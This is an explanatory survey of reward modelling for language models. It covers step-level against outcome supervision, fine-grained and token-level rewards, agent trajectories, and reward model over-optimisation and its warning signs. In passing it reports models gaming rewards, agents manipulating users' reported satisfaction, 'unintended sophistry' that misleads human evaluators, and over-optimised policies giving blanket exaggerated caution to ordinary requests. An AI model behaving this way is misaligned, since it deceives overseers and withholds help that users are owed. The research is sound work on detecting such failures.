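*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) notes that most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so marking one more solution "incorrect" adds little information.

The extra time needed to label steps, rather than only grade the whole solution, depends on whether there is an answer key. Suppose a ten-step solution first goes wrong at step 7, and each step takes 30 seconds to check. Without an answer key, an annotator has to read as far as step 7 to discover that the solution fails. That takes three and a half minutes and also locates the first mistake, so labelling the steps takes almost no extra time. With an answer key, an annotator can grade the whole solution in a few seconds, or a program can do it, so labelling the steps up to the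 first mistake adds about three and a half minutes. Labelling the last three steps, which build on the error, would add another minute and a half.

### Final answers against steps

Outcome supervision rewards only the final result, while process supervision rewards each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison of the two on a language task, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. A version of the model that learned only from whether its final answers were right was nearly as accurate as one that imitated full written solutions, with 23.5% of answers wrong compared with 22.3%. It needed only 1 to 4 tokens of human-written material per question, while the version that imitated solutions needed hundreds.

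The two models differed more in their reasoning. Annotators checked solutions that had reached the right answer and found at least one bad step in 19.8% of those from the first model and 11.4% of those from the second. In one example, the model worked out that a man uses 6 face masks a day, stated that "there are 2 days in a day", and arrived at the correct 12 masks for two days. The annotators often disagreed about such errors. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if it counted only solutions in which both annotators found a mistake, and 31.7% if it counted every solution in which at least one did.

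Uesato and colleagues also trained one reward model on step labels and another on outcomes, and used each to choose among 96 sampled solutions. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. The outcome model learned from 96 automatically graded solutions per problem. Choosing with the step-trained model left 14.1% of answers wrong, against 14.8% with the outcome-trained one, and bad reasoning fell to 3.5% and 4.4% respectively. The outcome-trained model had largely learned to judge individual steps without step labels. Its step-by-step predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers started the step-trained model from the outcome-trained one, so the two results are not fully independent.

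Uesato and colleagues warned that outcome labels may work unusually well in mathematics, since a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In other domains, bad conduct can improve the result, as when a model manipulates a user into reporting satisfaction.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI returned to the question with far more labels and harder problems, from a collection called MATH. Annotators marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, or nearly 11 per solution. The researchers then used reward models to pick the best of many solutions generated by a fixed model based on GPT-4. The reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It clearly beat the one trained on outcomes, which did only slightly better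 than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained model scored 72.9%, the outcome-trained model 63.8% and taking the most common answer 61.3%.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison in which the solutions were identical and only the labels differed. They used their large step-trained model in place of annotators and trained small reward models on the labels. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Outcome labels from the large model were second best, and automatic checks of the final answer were worst, probably because the large model could reject solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

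In "Let's Verify Step by Step", annotators mostly labelled solutions that the current reward model rated highly but whose final answer was wrong, since the reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In the main phase of collection, only 13% of the solutions were correct, but 74% of the labelled steps were. In a small-scale experiment with simulated rather than human annotators, random selection needed about 2.6 times as many labels to reach the same performance. Part of this advantage came from having answer keys, which identified the wrong answers before anyone read the solutions.

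Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference between their findings and the earlier near-tie to scale. In their curves, a small amount of step supervision does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues had made. But Lightman and colleagues never trained the solution-writing model against either reward model, so their results cover only how well the reward models judge solutions. Training a policy optimizes much harder against the scores.

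### Step labels without annotators

PRM800K was expensive to make, and researchers soon looked for cheaper step labels. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) took the solution up to a given step and had a model finish it eight times. If any of the eight attempts reached the known answer, the step counted as good. A softer label is the share of attempts that succeeded. For the ten-step solution above, this replaces a few minutes of an annotator's time with 80 sampled completions. Reinforcement learning on these step rewards raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With outcome rewards, the model reached 81.8% and 31.3%.

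Such labels measure how likely the model is to reach the right answer from a given step, which is only a proxy for whether that step was correct. If a model has a 5% chance of reaching the right answer after a wrong step, at least one of eight attempts will succeed 34% of the time, and the wrong step will count as good. On a hard problem where the chance is only 10% even after a correct step, all eight attempts will fail 43% of the time, and the correct step will count as bad.

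To measure how much this matters, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained reward models on step labels from different sources and tested them in two ways. In ProcessBench, the model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none, and its score combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions. In the other test, the model had to pick the best of eight solutions.

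| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench score | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Sampled completions, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model judging each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were by far the best for finding errors, despite having less than a third as much data as the two largest sets. Part of the gap could come from differences in the solutions, since only the two sets of 860,000 share the same ones. For picking answers, the source of the labels made little difference, and every reward model did worse than taking the most common answer, which was right 66.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues traced the mismatch to solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. A good error-finder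 rejects these solutions, but the best-of-eight test counts them as correct. They got better labels by keeping only the solutions where sampling and the model judge agreed on the location of the error. This filter discarded about 60% of the data, and the remaining labels did as well on ProcessBench as the judge's labels.

Step rewards nevertheless became less common as the main training signal for reasoning models. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model released in January 2025, abandoned them after early trials. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that they found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, and that they expected the policy to exploit any learned step reward. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns of this exploitation. A reward model trained on step judgements can therefore be good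 at checking solutions but still provide a poor training signal.

More recent methods try to get judgements of steps from labels on outcomes, much as the outcome-trained model of 2022 did by accident. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which derives a reward for each step from outcome labels and keeps updating the reward model on the policy's new solutions. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model earns reward only for predicting correctly whether a whole solution is right. Checking the steps as it thinks should help it predict better, so training should strengthen the checking. All of these methods need an outcome that someone or something can verify.

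### Marking sentences and phrases

Most writing has no final answer to check. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked annotators to mark what was wrong with a paragraph-length answer, and where. They used three kinds of error, each with its own unit:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, by clause
- false or unverifiable statements, by sentence
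- missing information, for the whole answer

The units were chosen by testing how well annotators agreed. Two people marking the same answer seldom chose exactly the same words, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a given clause or sentence contained an error. The same difficulty appeared later in *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026), where annotators of academic text often identified the same unsupported claim but highlighted stretches of different lengths. Missing information has no location in the text, so its label has to cover the whole answer.

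Each kind of error had its own reward model, and the policy received each reward at the end of the clause, sentence or answer being scored. For comparison, the same annotators also stated preferences among four answers to each question. Marking errors and stating preferences each took about 6 minutes per question and paid $1.65, but the error marking covered only one answer and included writing a corrected version.

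Annotators found fewer errors of every kind in text from the policy trained on detailed feedback than in text from the one trained on preferences. Their overall preferences were much closer. They preferred the first policy's answer on 61 of 200 questions (30.5%) and the second's on 49 (24.5%), with ties on the rest, and that difference could easily be chance. But detailed labels were easier to learn from. The reward model for missing information predicted annotators' comparisons 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the overall preference model.

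Separate rewards also let engineers decide how much each fault matters, a decision that annotators make implicitly when they compare whole responses. When Wu, Hu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, the average answer shrank from 110 to 75 tokens and became less complete. Removing the relevance reward led the policy to copy long stretches of the source passages.

Another experiment in the same work isolates the effect of timing. The task was to make GPT-2, an early language model, produce less toxic text, and an existing toxicity classifier supplied the reward. If $T$ is the classifier's score for the text so far, one policy received $1 - T(y)$ at the end of the response $y$. The other received the change in the score after each sentence:

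$$\sum_{j} \big[T(y_1 \dots y_{j-1}) - T(y_1 \dots y_j)\big] = T(\text{empty text}) - T(y)$$

The intermediate scores cancel, so the total rewards under the two schemes differ only by a constant. Both policies were trained towards the same goal with the same classifier, but measured toxicity was 0.081 with sentence rewards and 0.130 with a single reward. Sentence rewards also produced more fluent text. Knowing where the toxicity started helped, even without any new judgement of the whole text.

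In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in two long responses, ticked reasons, and then said which response was better. This took 455 seconds per pair, not much longer than the 419 seconds for the choice alone, presumably because careful comparison already requires people to notice the faults. The model then rewrote its own response one disliked passage at a time, and training treated each new version as preferred to the previous one.

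Human judges compared the resulting models, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. The model trained on ordinary choices scored 1465 and the one trained on the step-by-step rewrites scored 1634, a gap that corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The size of the gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4 to 247 points. Training on just the original and the final rewrite, which still compares two whole responses, scored 1612, not significantly lower than 1634. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing what to fix, and little came from splitting the correction into small pairs. CH-Wang and colleagues also found negligible agreement on the exact passages and reasons, but they did not ask annotators to mark every fault, so two people could mark different passages without disagreeing.

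### Finer rewards from ordinary preferences

Rewards can be assigned to smaller units than the ones annotators judge. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out that learning a reward for each step doesn't necessarily require labels on each step. Christiano and colleagues had already used a reward model that scored every timestep, with the Bradley-Terry model comparing the summed scores of two clips. One comparison constrains only the sums, but similar moments recur in many clips, so fitting all the comparisons together can separate their contributions.

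Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, applied the idea to phrases. They started a new segment wherever the language model was unsure of the next token, because the words inside a phrase are easier to predict than the start of a new one. Their reward model scores each segment, and the score of a response with $T$ segments is the average:

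$$e(x,y) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x, y_{<t}, y_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is a segment and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. The ordinary preference loss then compares $e(x,y_w)$ with $e(x,y_l)$, so existing labels on whole responses are enough. The researchers trained policies with rewards that covered different amounts of text. The table gives their win rates on two sets of instructions, AlpacaEval 2.0 (corrected for length) and Arena-Hard, as judged by GPT-4-class models.

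| Unit that receives a reward | Phi-3-mini, AlpacaEval | Phi-3-mini, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.9% | 25.1% | 16.3% | 10.4% |
| Whole response | 27.1% | 31.3% | 21.2% | 18.7% |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.8% | – | – |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.0% | 25.1% | 30.4% |
| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% | 23.8% | 26.0% |

Scoring segments worked best throughout, and scoring tokens was sometimes worse than scoring whole responses. A token may be a fragment such as "neo", whose value depends on what follows. But the gains from segments depend on how the training is implemented. Using the whole-response reward model to score segments left the policy worse than before training, at 14.4% on AlpacaEval, and using the segment model without rescaling its scores for their position in the response gave 19.6%. The advantage of segments may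 partly reflect how carefully Yin and colleagues adapted the training to them.

Researchers have since developed better ways to divide the score among tokens. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, estimate how much an existing reward model's score would change if each token in turn were replaced with a blank. Measuring this directly would take one run of the reward model per token, so they approximate all the changes at once from the gradient of the score. One 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 11.5 percentage points higher on a 2024 mathematics competition than with a reward for the outcome alone, and another scored 4.9 points higher on visual mathematics problems. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) changes the training of the reward model so that its score for an unfinished response equals the expected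 score of the finished one. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides each sentence's reward among its tokens while keeping the total fixed. A model trained with DPO already provides a reward for each token, because DPO expresses a response's score as a sum of log-probability ratios over tokens. A method called Reinforced Token Optimization uses these rewards in PPO, as *ARCA* (2026) explains.

None of these methods takes any annotator time, so human labels on sentences now have to outperform them, not just a single score at the end. But dividing a score can't add information that the original labels lacked. If annotators overlooked a false date in the third sentence of every response, redistributing their scores wouldn't reveal it.

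### Judging a turn or a conversation

The natural units to judge in a conversation are the single reply, or turn, and the whole exchange. Most preference data covers one reply. For HelpSteer3, Wang, Zeng and colleagues showed annotators the earlier conversation but asked for a preference only between two versions of the last reply. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) attributes models' poor planning over long conversations to training on single replies. For example, if a model asks which country a contract is for, an annotator comparing single replies may prefer a reply that guesses, because the benefit of asking appears two turns later.

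*MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) simulated five-turn conversations and had a language model rate each whole conversation on behalf of users such as a child or an expert. Choosing the best reply at each turn could make the conversation worse, because replies that were acceptable individually led to harmful outcomes.

Evidence from human labels suggests the opposite. *InterMT* (2025) collected both kinds of preference on conversations that mix text and images, and found that learning from single turns generally captured people's values better than learning directly from whole conversations. This is what credit assignment would predict, since a label on a whole conversation has to be shared among all its replies. The two findings can both be true, because labels on turns are easier to learn from but miss whatever depends on the sequence. A sensible compromise is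 to label turns and add some judgements of complete conversations. Simply showing annotators or models more context does not seem to help much. In *AIR* (2025), preference pairs with multi-turn contexts gave a marginal gain on follow-up questions and none on single-turn tests.

### Agent runs too long to read

Language models increasingly work as agents, which take many actions in a row, such as searching, editing files and running programs. If an agent takes 200 actions and each produces 500 tokens of text, the record is 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words. Reading it at 250 words a minute takes five hours, so comparing two such runs to produce one label would take more than a working day.

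Judging only the result makes credit assignment much harder than in the ten-step example, and some conduct leaves no trace in the result. Uesato and colleagues gave another reason to judge actions separately. An agent trained on users' eventual satisfaction gains by changing what users want, or how they report it. If people judge each action on its merits, later changes in their preferences don't affect its reward. However, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes, an agent's action can't usually be marked right or wrong like a step of algebra, so its value has to be estimated from eventual outcomes.

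A middle course is to show annotators excerpts, as Christiano and colleagues did with clips, but an excerpt ends before its consequences appear. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) examines how to interpret choices between such excerpts. The usual model assumes that people add up the rewards within each excerpt. In the paper's example, a robot crosses a grid towards treasure and receives a reward of −1 for each move. Excerpt A has one move and excerpt B has two, so the usual model predicts that people will tend to prefer A, with a total of −1, to B, with −2. But a person who sees that B brings the robot closer to the treasure will prefer B.

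Marklund and Van Roy propose that people judge an excerpt by the rewards in it plus what they expect to follow:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The first part adds up the rewards for the actions $a_t$ taken in situations $s_t$. The second, $V(s_T)$, is the person's estimate of the future's value after the excerpt ends. If the person values the future at 3 after A and 6 after B, the scores are 2 and 4, so the person prefers B.

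Separating the two parts matters when the person is mistaken. Someone who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around may prefer A because they expect the robot to leave on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure. An earlier model scores each action by how close it comes to the best available one. It also accounts for the future but assumes that the person's beliefs are correct, so anyone using it would conclude that the person values being on the left. Under the new model, the mistake affects $V$ but not the reward for treasure. Marklund and Van Roy prove more generally that the reward function learned from the excerpts ranks complete futures as the person would, provided that some reward function describes the person's preferences over complete futures and that the person judges every excerpt by imagining its continuation in one consistent way.

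Suppose annotators compare excerpts from a software agent's work and prefer those in which it reads error logs before changing code. They probably prefer this because reading the logs tends to lead to a working fix. A reward model that assumes preferences depend on the total reward within each excerpt would reward log-reading itself, and a policy could then collect reward by reading logs indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues may have seen a harmless version of this effect. With 1,400 simulated labels, their robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward, perhaps because the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually came before high rewards. The theory has had only small computational tests, and its second assumption is hard to meet for annotators who see 2% of a run and may have little idea what comes next. A short account of the agent's goal and progress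 would help them estimate this.

### When finer labels repay their cost

If a fine label takes $t_f$ minutes and a coarse one $t_c$, fine labels save annotator time when they reduce the number needed by more than a factor of $t_f / t_c$. For the marked passages of CH-Wang and colleagues, the ratio was 1.09, so needing 8% fewer labels would make up for the extra time. For a proof that someone has to read anyway, the ratio is close to 1. If an annotator can check a final answer in 5 seconds but needs three and a half minutes to find the faulty step, the ratio is 42, and nothing in these experiments suggests that step labels reduce the number needed by that much. In that case, step labels are worth collecting only if the reasoning itself has to be sound, as in teaching, or to train a checker that finds errors.

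The calculation depends on people applying the finer label consistently. They can often tell whether a sentence is false, but they are much less consistent about where a fault begins and ends, so the sentence is a better unit than the phrase for most human labels. Qualities such as tone, balance and completeness belong to the whole response, and annotators can't judge them piece by piece.

For ordinary assistant training, this favours keeping the comparison of whole responses and asking annotators to mark the few sentences that decided it. The case for marking is strongest for long factual answers, because annotators have already read them and the faults are easy to locate. It is weaker for short replies, where one label covers little more than a sentence anyway. It is still unclear how much human marking adds to rewards that software can now divide up automatically, because neither Wu, Hu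 and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues compared the two with the same annotation budget.

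## How a reward model goes out of date

A reward model learns from responses that the starting model wrote, but reinforcement learning moves the policy towards text unlike anything the annotators judged. The old labels are still accurate, but they don't cover this new text, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

### Why old labels stop helping

Suppose a company trains an assistant to answer customers' questions. The starting model's answers run from 50 to 100 words, and annotators tend to prefer the longer ones because they contain more of the necessary detail. If people judged answers of every length, the scores implied by their choices would follow $2L - L^2/2$, where $L$ is the length in hundreds of words. Scores would peak at 200 words and then fall, because customers would have to search longer answers for what they needed. The reward model was trained only on the short answers, and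 it has learned the straight line $0.25 + 1.25L$.

| Length of answer | Reward model's score | Score implied by people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 words | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 200 words | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 300 words | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 400 words | 5.3 | 0.0 |

Training first lengthens the answers from 100 to 200 words, and customers are better off. But the reward model's score keeps rising with length, so training keeps lengthening them. At 300 words the answers are no better than the starting model's 100-word answers, and at 400 they are worse.

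More labels on the old kind of pair would barely help. For answers of 50 and 75 words, the straight line predicts that 57.7% of annotators will prefer the longer one, and the true figure is 58.5%. It would take about 17,000 labels on such pairs to tell those two numbers apart with reasonable confidence. For answers of 200 and 300 words, the line predicts 78% and the true figure is 38%, so half a dozen labels would reveal the error. But nobody can collect those labels until the policy or a person writes answers of that length.

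The reward model can also mislead without any extrapolation. Its scores contain errors even on familiar text, and training favours whatever scores highest, which includes responses that are merely overrated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case. Let a response's true quality $X$ and the reward model's error $Z$ be independent and normally distributed with mean zero, so that the score is $\hat{x} = X + Z$. Then

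$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x} \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the errors have a third of the variance of true quality, three quarters of any gain in score is a real gain in quality. The policy is worse than its score suggests, but a higher score still means a better response. Such errors can't explain why quality eventually falls, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the reward model's failure on unfamiliar text.

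### Evidence from human judges

Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of summarising policies against one early reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some moved much further from the starting model than others. Annotators then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, annotators preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually they liked the higher-scoring policies less.

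Fixed automatic measures also lose accuracy as the model changes. ROUGE, which scores a summary by its overlap with a reference, agreed with annotators about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, or chance, on summaries from the policies trained on human feedback. The learned reward models still agreed with annotators 62% of the time on those later summaries.

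Repeating such human evaluations throughout training is expensive, so Bai and colleagues used a check that needs no new labels. They split their data into halves of about 70,000 comparisons and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained policies against one model and used the other only for scoring. The two models' scores were similar until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples (responses written by the policy, not human labels). After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the held-out one. Larger reward models were less prone to this than smaller ones.

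The same team saw over-optimisation affect harmful requests before ordinary requests for help, a difference that a single average over all prompts would have hidden. Earlier in the project, many of their policies answered every remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, such as telling anyone who expressed displeasure to seek professional help. The policy's average score on harmful requests had reached the upper tail of the scores in the labelled data, while its average on ordinary requests was still well inside the range.

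Bai and colleagues' final reward model was also less accurate on better responses. It picked the response that annotators preferred in 74% of pairs from the early model, 70% of pairs from rejection sampling (where the early model writes several responses and a reward model picks the best) and 67% of pairs from later policies. Bai and colleagues interpret the decline mainly as a sign that good responses are harder to tell apart. The reward model had trained on all three kinds of data, so the decline isn't evidence that it had gone out of date. It had fewer training comparisons from the later policies (22,000) than from rejection sampling (52,000), which may also have lowered its accuracy.

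### How over-optimisation scales

Measuring the whole curve with human labels would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced the annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used its labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then optimise a policy against a proxy and use the gold model to measure how good the policy really was, without paying for human labels.

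They measured how far the policy had moved by $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. Bai and colleagues explain why the square root is natural: for small changes to the policy, the reward rises in proportion to the change while the KL divergence rises with its square. With the gold score set to 0 at the start, the results fitted two formulas, one for picking the best of $n$ responses and one for reinforcement learning:

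$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constant $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ sets how fast the errors offset that rise. Each method has its own values of $a$ and $b$. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula on values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where it equals $b\,e^{a/b-1}$. If, for illustration, $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.48 when $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$, a KL divergence of about 55. It falls back to zero at $d = e^3 \approx 20$, a KL divergence of about 400. Lowering $b$ by a tenth, to 0.18, raises the peak score by about a quarter and nearly doubles the KL divergence at which it occurs.

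Under reinforcement learning, larger reward models improved $b$, which fell smoothly as size increased, while $a$ hardly depended on size. More labels also gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but the constants did not change regularly with the number of labels. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same labels four times instead of once made no difference, whereas using four times as many labels helped substantially. There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally robust, whether they reached that loss through size or through data.

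Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters began to over-optimise at almost the same KL divergence, though the larger one started better and gained less.

The formula also shows what fresh labels could repair. Suppose the trainers cover the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and fit a new reward model before each one. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the final score is

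$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b \log d) + b\,d \log k$$

The extra term contains only $b$, so new labels counter the errors on unfamiliar text but not the ordinary overrating that lowers $a$. With the illustrative numbers above, four stages would lift the score at $d = 7.4$ from 1.48 to 3.5. That estimate is surely too optimistic, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down for many short stages. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports simulations in which the gains levelled off after three rounds.

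All of these results depend on a gold model that is built like its proxies and produces labels without noise. The experiments also leave out any gap between what annotators choose and what the trainers want, such as the preference for copied sentences that misled Ziegler and colleagues.

### What later work confirmed and revised

The basic curve has held up well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, so doing without a separate reward model does not protect against stale labels. The reinforcement learning formula fitted about twice as closely as a quadratic in the KL divergence when GPT-4's judgements stood in for the gold score. Wolf and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model, saw policies from the first round collapse beyond a KL divergence of about 200, scoring worse than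 the starting model.

The missing piece was the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as a selection problem. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ lies about $s\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above the average, so each further gain requires multiplying the number of candidates. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and in their model the labels give no information about any other response. If a fraction $p$ of the responses is relevant to a given prompt, and the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true quality is at most

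$$s\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. The policy could safely move further while $K$ is smaller than the logarithm, but beyond that point, moving further can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the logarithm, so with 500 times as many labels, the KL budget can about double and the attainable gain rises by about 40%.

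Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ over the same range, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For their smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the square root is less certain than the logarithm. The team reweighted or selected responses from a fixed model and never trained a policy. The experiment therefore shows the effect of selecting harder among familiar responses, and may understate the effect when training produces new ones.

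Even unlimited old labels might not be enough. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that a reward model trained on the starting model's responses converges to the best fit for those responses. That fit generally differs from the best fit for the current policy's responses, unless some setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. In the customer-service example, a million labels on short answers would determine the slope of the line very precisely, but the reward model could still only fit a straight line.

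A more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge creative writing by imitating a gold model that had learned from Reddit votes. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test set than judges that gave only a verdict, but they produced worse policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. Further training raised one reasoning judge's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3% but made the judge a worse source of reward.

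The same experiments qualify what Gao and colleagues found about policy size. Under reasoning judges, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion one at about step 130. Both results may hold, because Gao and colleagues measured distance by KL divergence instead of training steps, but a schedule for collecting new labels that fits one policy may not fit a larger one.

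In some runs, nothing goes wrong. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge scored a small model's answers to questions with known solutions. The average reward it gave stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the model had found no way to inflate its score. However, the run was short, and a task with clear right answers offers less to exploit than open-ended writing.

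### Signs that new labels are due

One sign that takes no extra work to track is the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, which is available at every step. A policy that has moved much further than in earlier successful runs is worth checking, but no single value signals danger in every case. Picking the best of 1,000 responses has a KL divergence of about 6, while reinforcement learning can go past 100 and still improve. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can drift in ways that don't affect quality, and that a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. KL divergence works best for comparing runs that use the same method and similar data.

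The scores themselves are a second free source of evidence. If the policy's responses now score higher than nearly everything in the labelled data, the reward model is probably extrapolating, as happened with harmful requests in Bai and colleagues' work. Checking each kind of prompt separately helps. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also recommends looking at individual responses with an unusually high reward but weak support from independent checks. However, scores can stay in the normal range while the policy exploits an error, because an overrated response may score no higher than a good one.

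Disagreement between held-out reward models is more specific. Measuring it reduces accuracy somewhat, because each model trains on only part of the data, but it takes no annotator time. However, both models learn from the same annotators judging the same kind of responses. Two reward models for the customer-service assistant would both score 400-word answers highly, and so would agree about them. Bai and colleagues also warn that the two models' failures may be correlated. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to collect labels, but new labels may be needed even when the models agree.

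The most direct test is to ask people whether the policy is still improving. If the reward rises by one point, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that annotators will prefer the new responses to the old ones 73% of the time. If they prefer them only half the time, the reward no longer matches their preferences. But telling a win rate of 60% from one of 55% with reasonable confidence takes nearly 800 comparisons for each version of the policy, so a small decline can go unnoticed for some time.

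A gap between reward and win rate can also come from how the two are measured rather than from an outdated reward model. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model greatly overestimated how much annotators would prefer later policies. A large part of the gap arose because annotators talked with the policies from the first message, while the reward model scored single replies to conversations that other models had written. Scoring the same conversations that annotators judged removes that source of error.

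Human win rates can be misleading when the policy has learned to exploit the judges. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) discusses research from 2024 on "unintended sophistry", in which RLHF made a model's performance look better to human evaluators than it was. Win rates can also hide a loss of variety, because a judge who reads one pair at a time may like the same opening line every time. In one of the runs by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the highest-rated policy's stories opened with the same line.

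The last sign is falling accuracy on fresh pairs. Annotators compare a few hundred pairs from the current policy, and the trainers count how often the reward model picks the same response. A fixed test set won't do, because it contains the old responses. The drop from 74% to 67% shows why the number needs care, since accuracy falls when pairs get harder even if the reward model is as good as ever. Two comparisons help to separate these causes:

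- If several annotators judge the same fresh pairs and agree with each other as often as before, the pairs are no harder and the reward model has probably gone stale.
- The gap between two scores implies how often the reward model should be right. If it predicts 80% on average and achieves 67%, it is overconfident on the new responses.

Fresh pairs also can't reveal a fault shared by every response the current policy writes, because both responses in each pair have it. Some pairs should therefore compare the current policy's response with one from the starting model or a human writer, as Stiennon and colleagues did with their reference summaries.

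A sensible routine is to track the free signs and the held-out reward model continuously and to buy a few hundred fresh labels whenever one of them changes, with an occasional batch even when none does. If the change turns out to be a false alarm, the labels can still be used to train the next reward model.

### Holding out without new labels

The usual first response is to strengthen the KL penalty, but this may only delay the problem. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a stronger penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier. They warned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. Too strong a penalty also wastes good labels. Raychev and colleagues tried five strengths, and the weakest produced the best policy. In the runs whose KL divergence they recorded, the weakest penalty gave a peak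 of 1122 Elo points, compared with 357 for the strongest.

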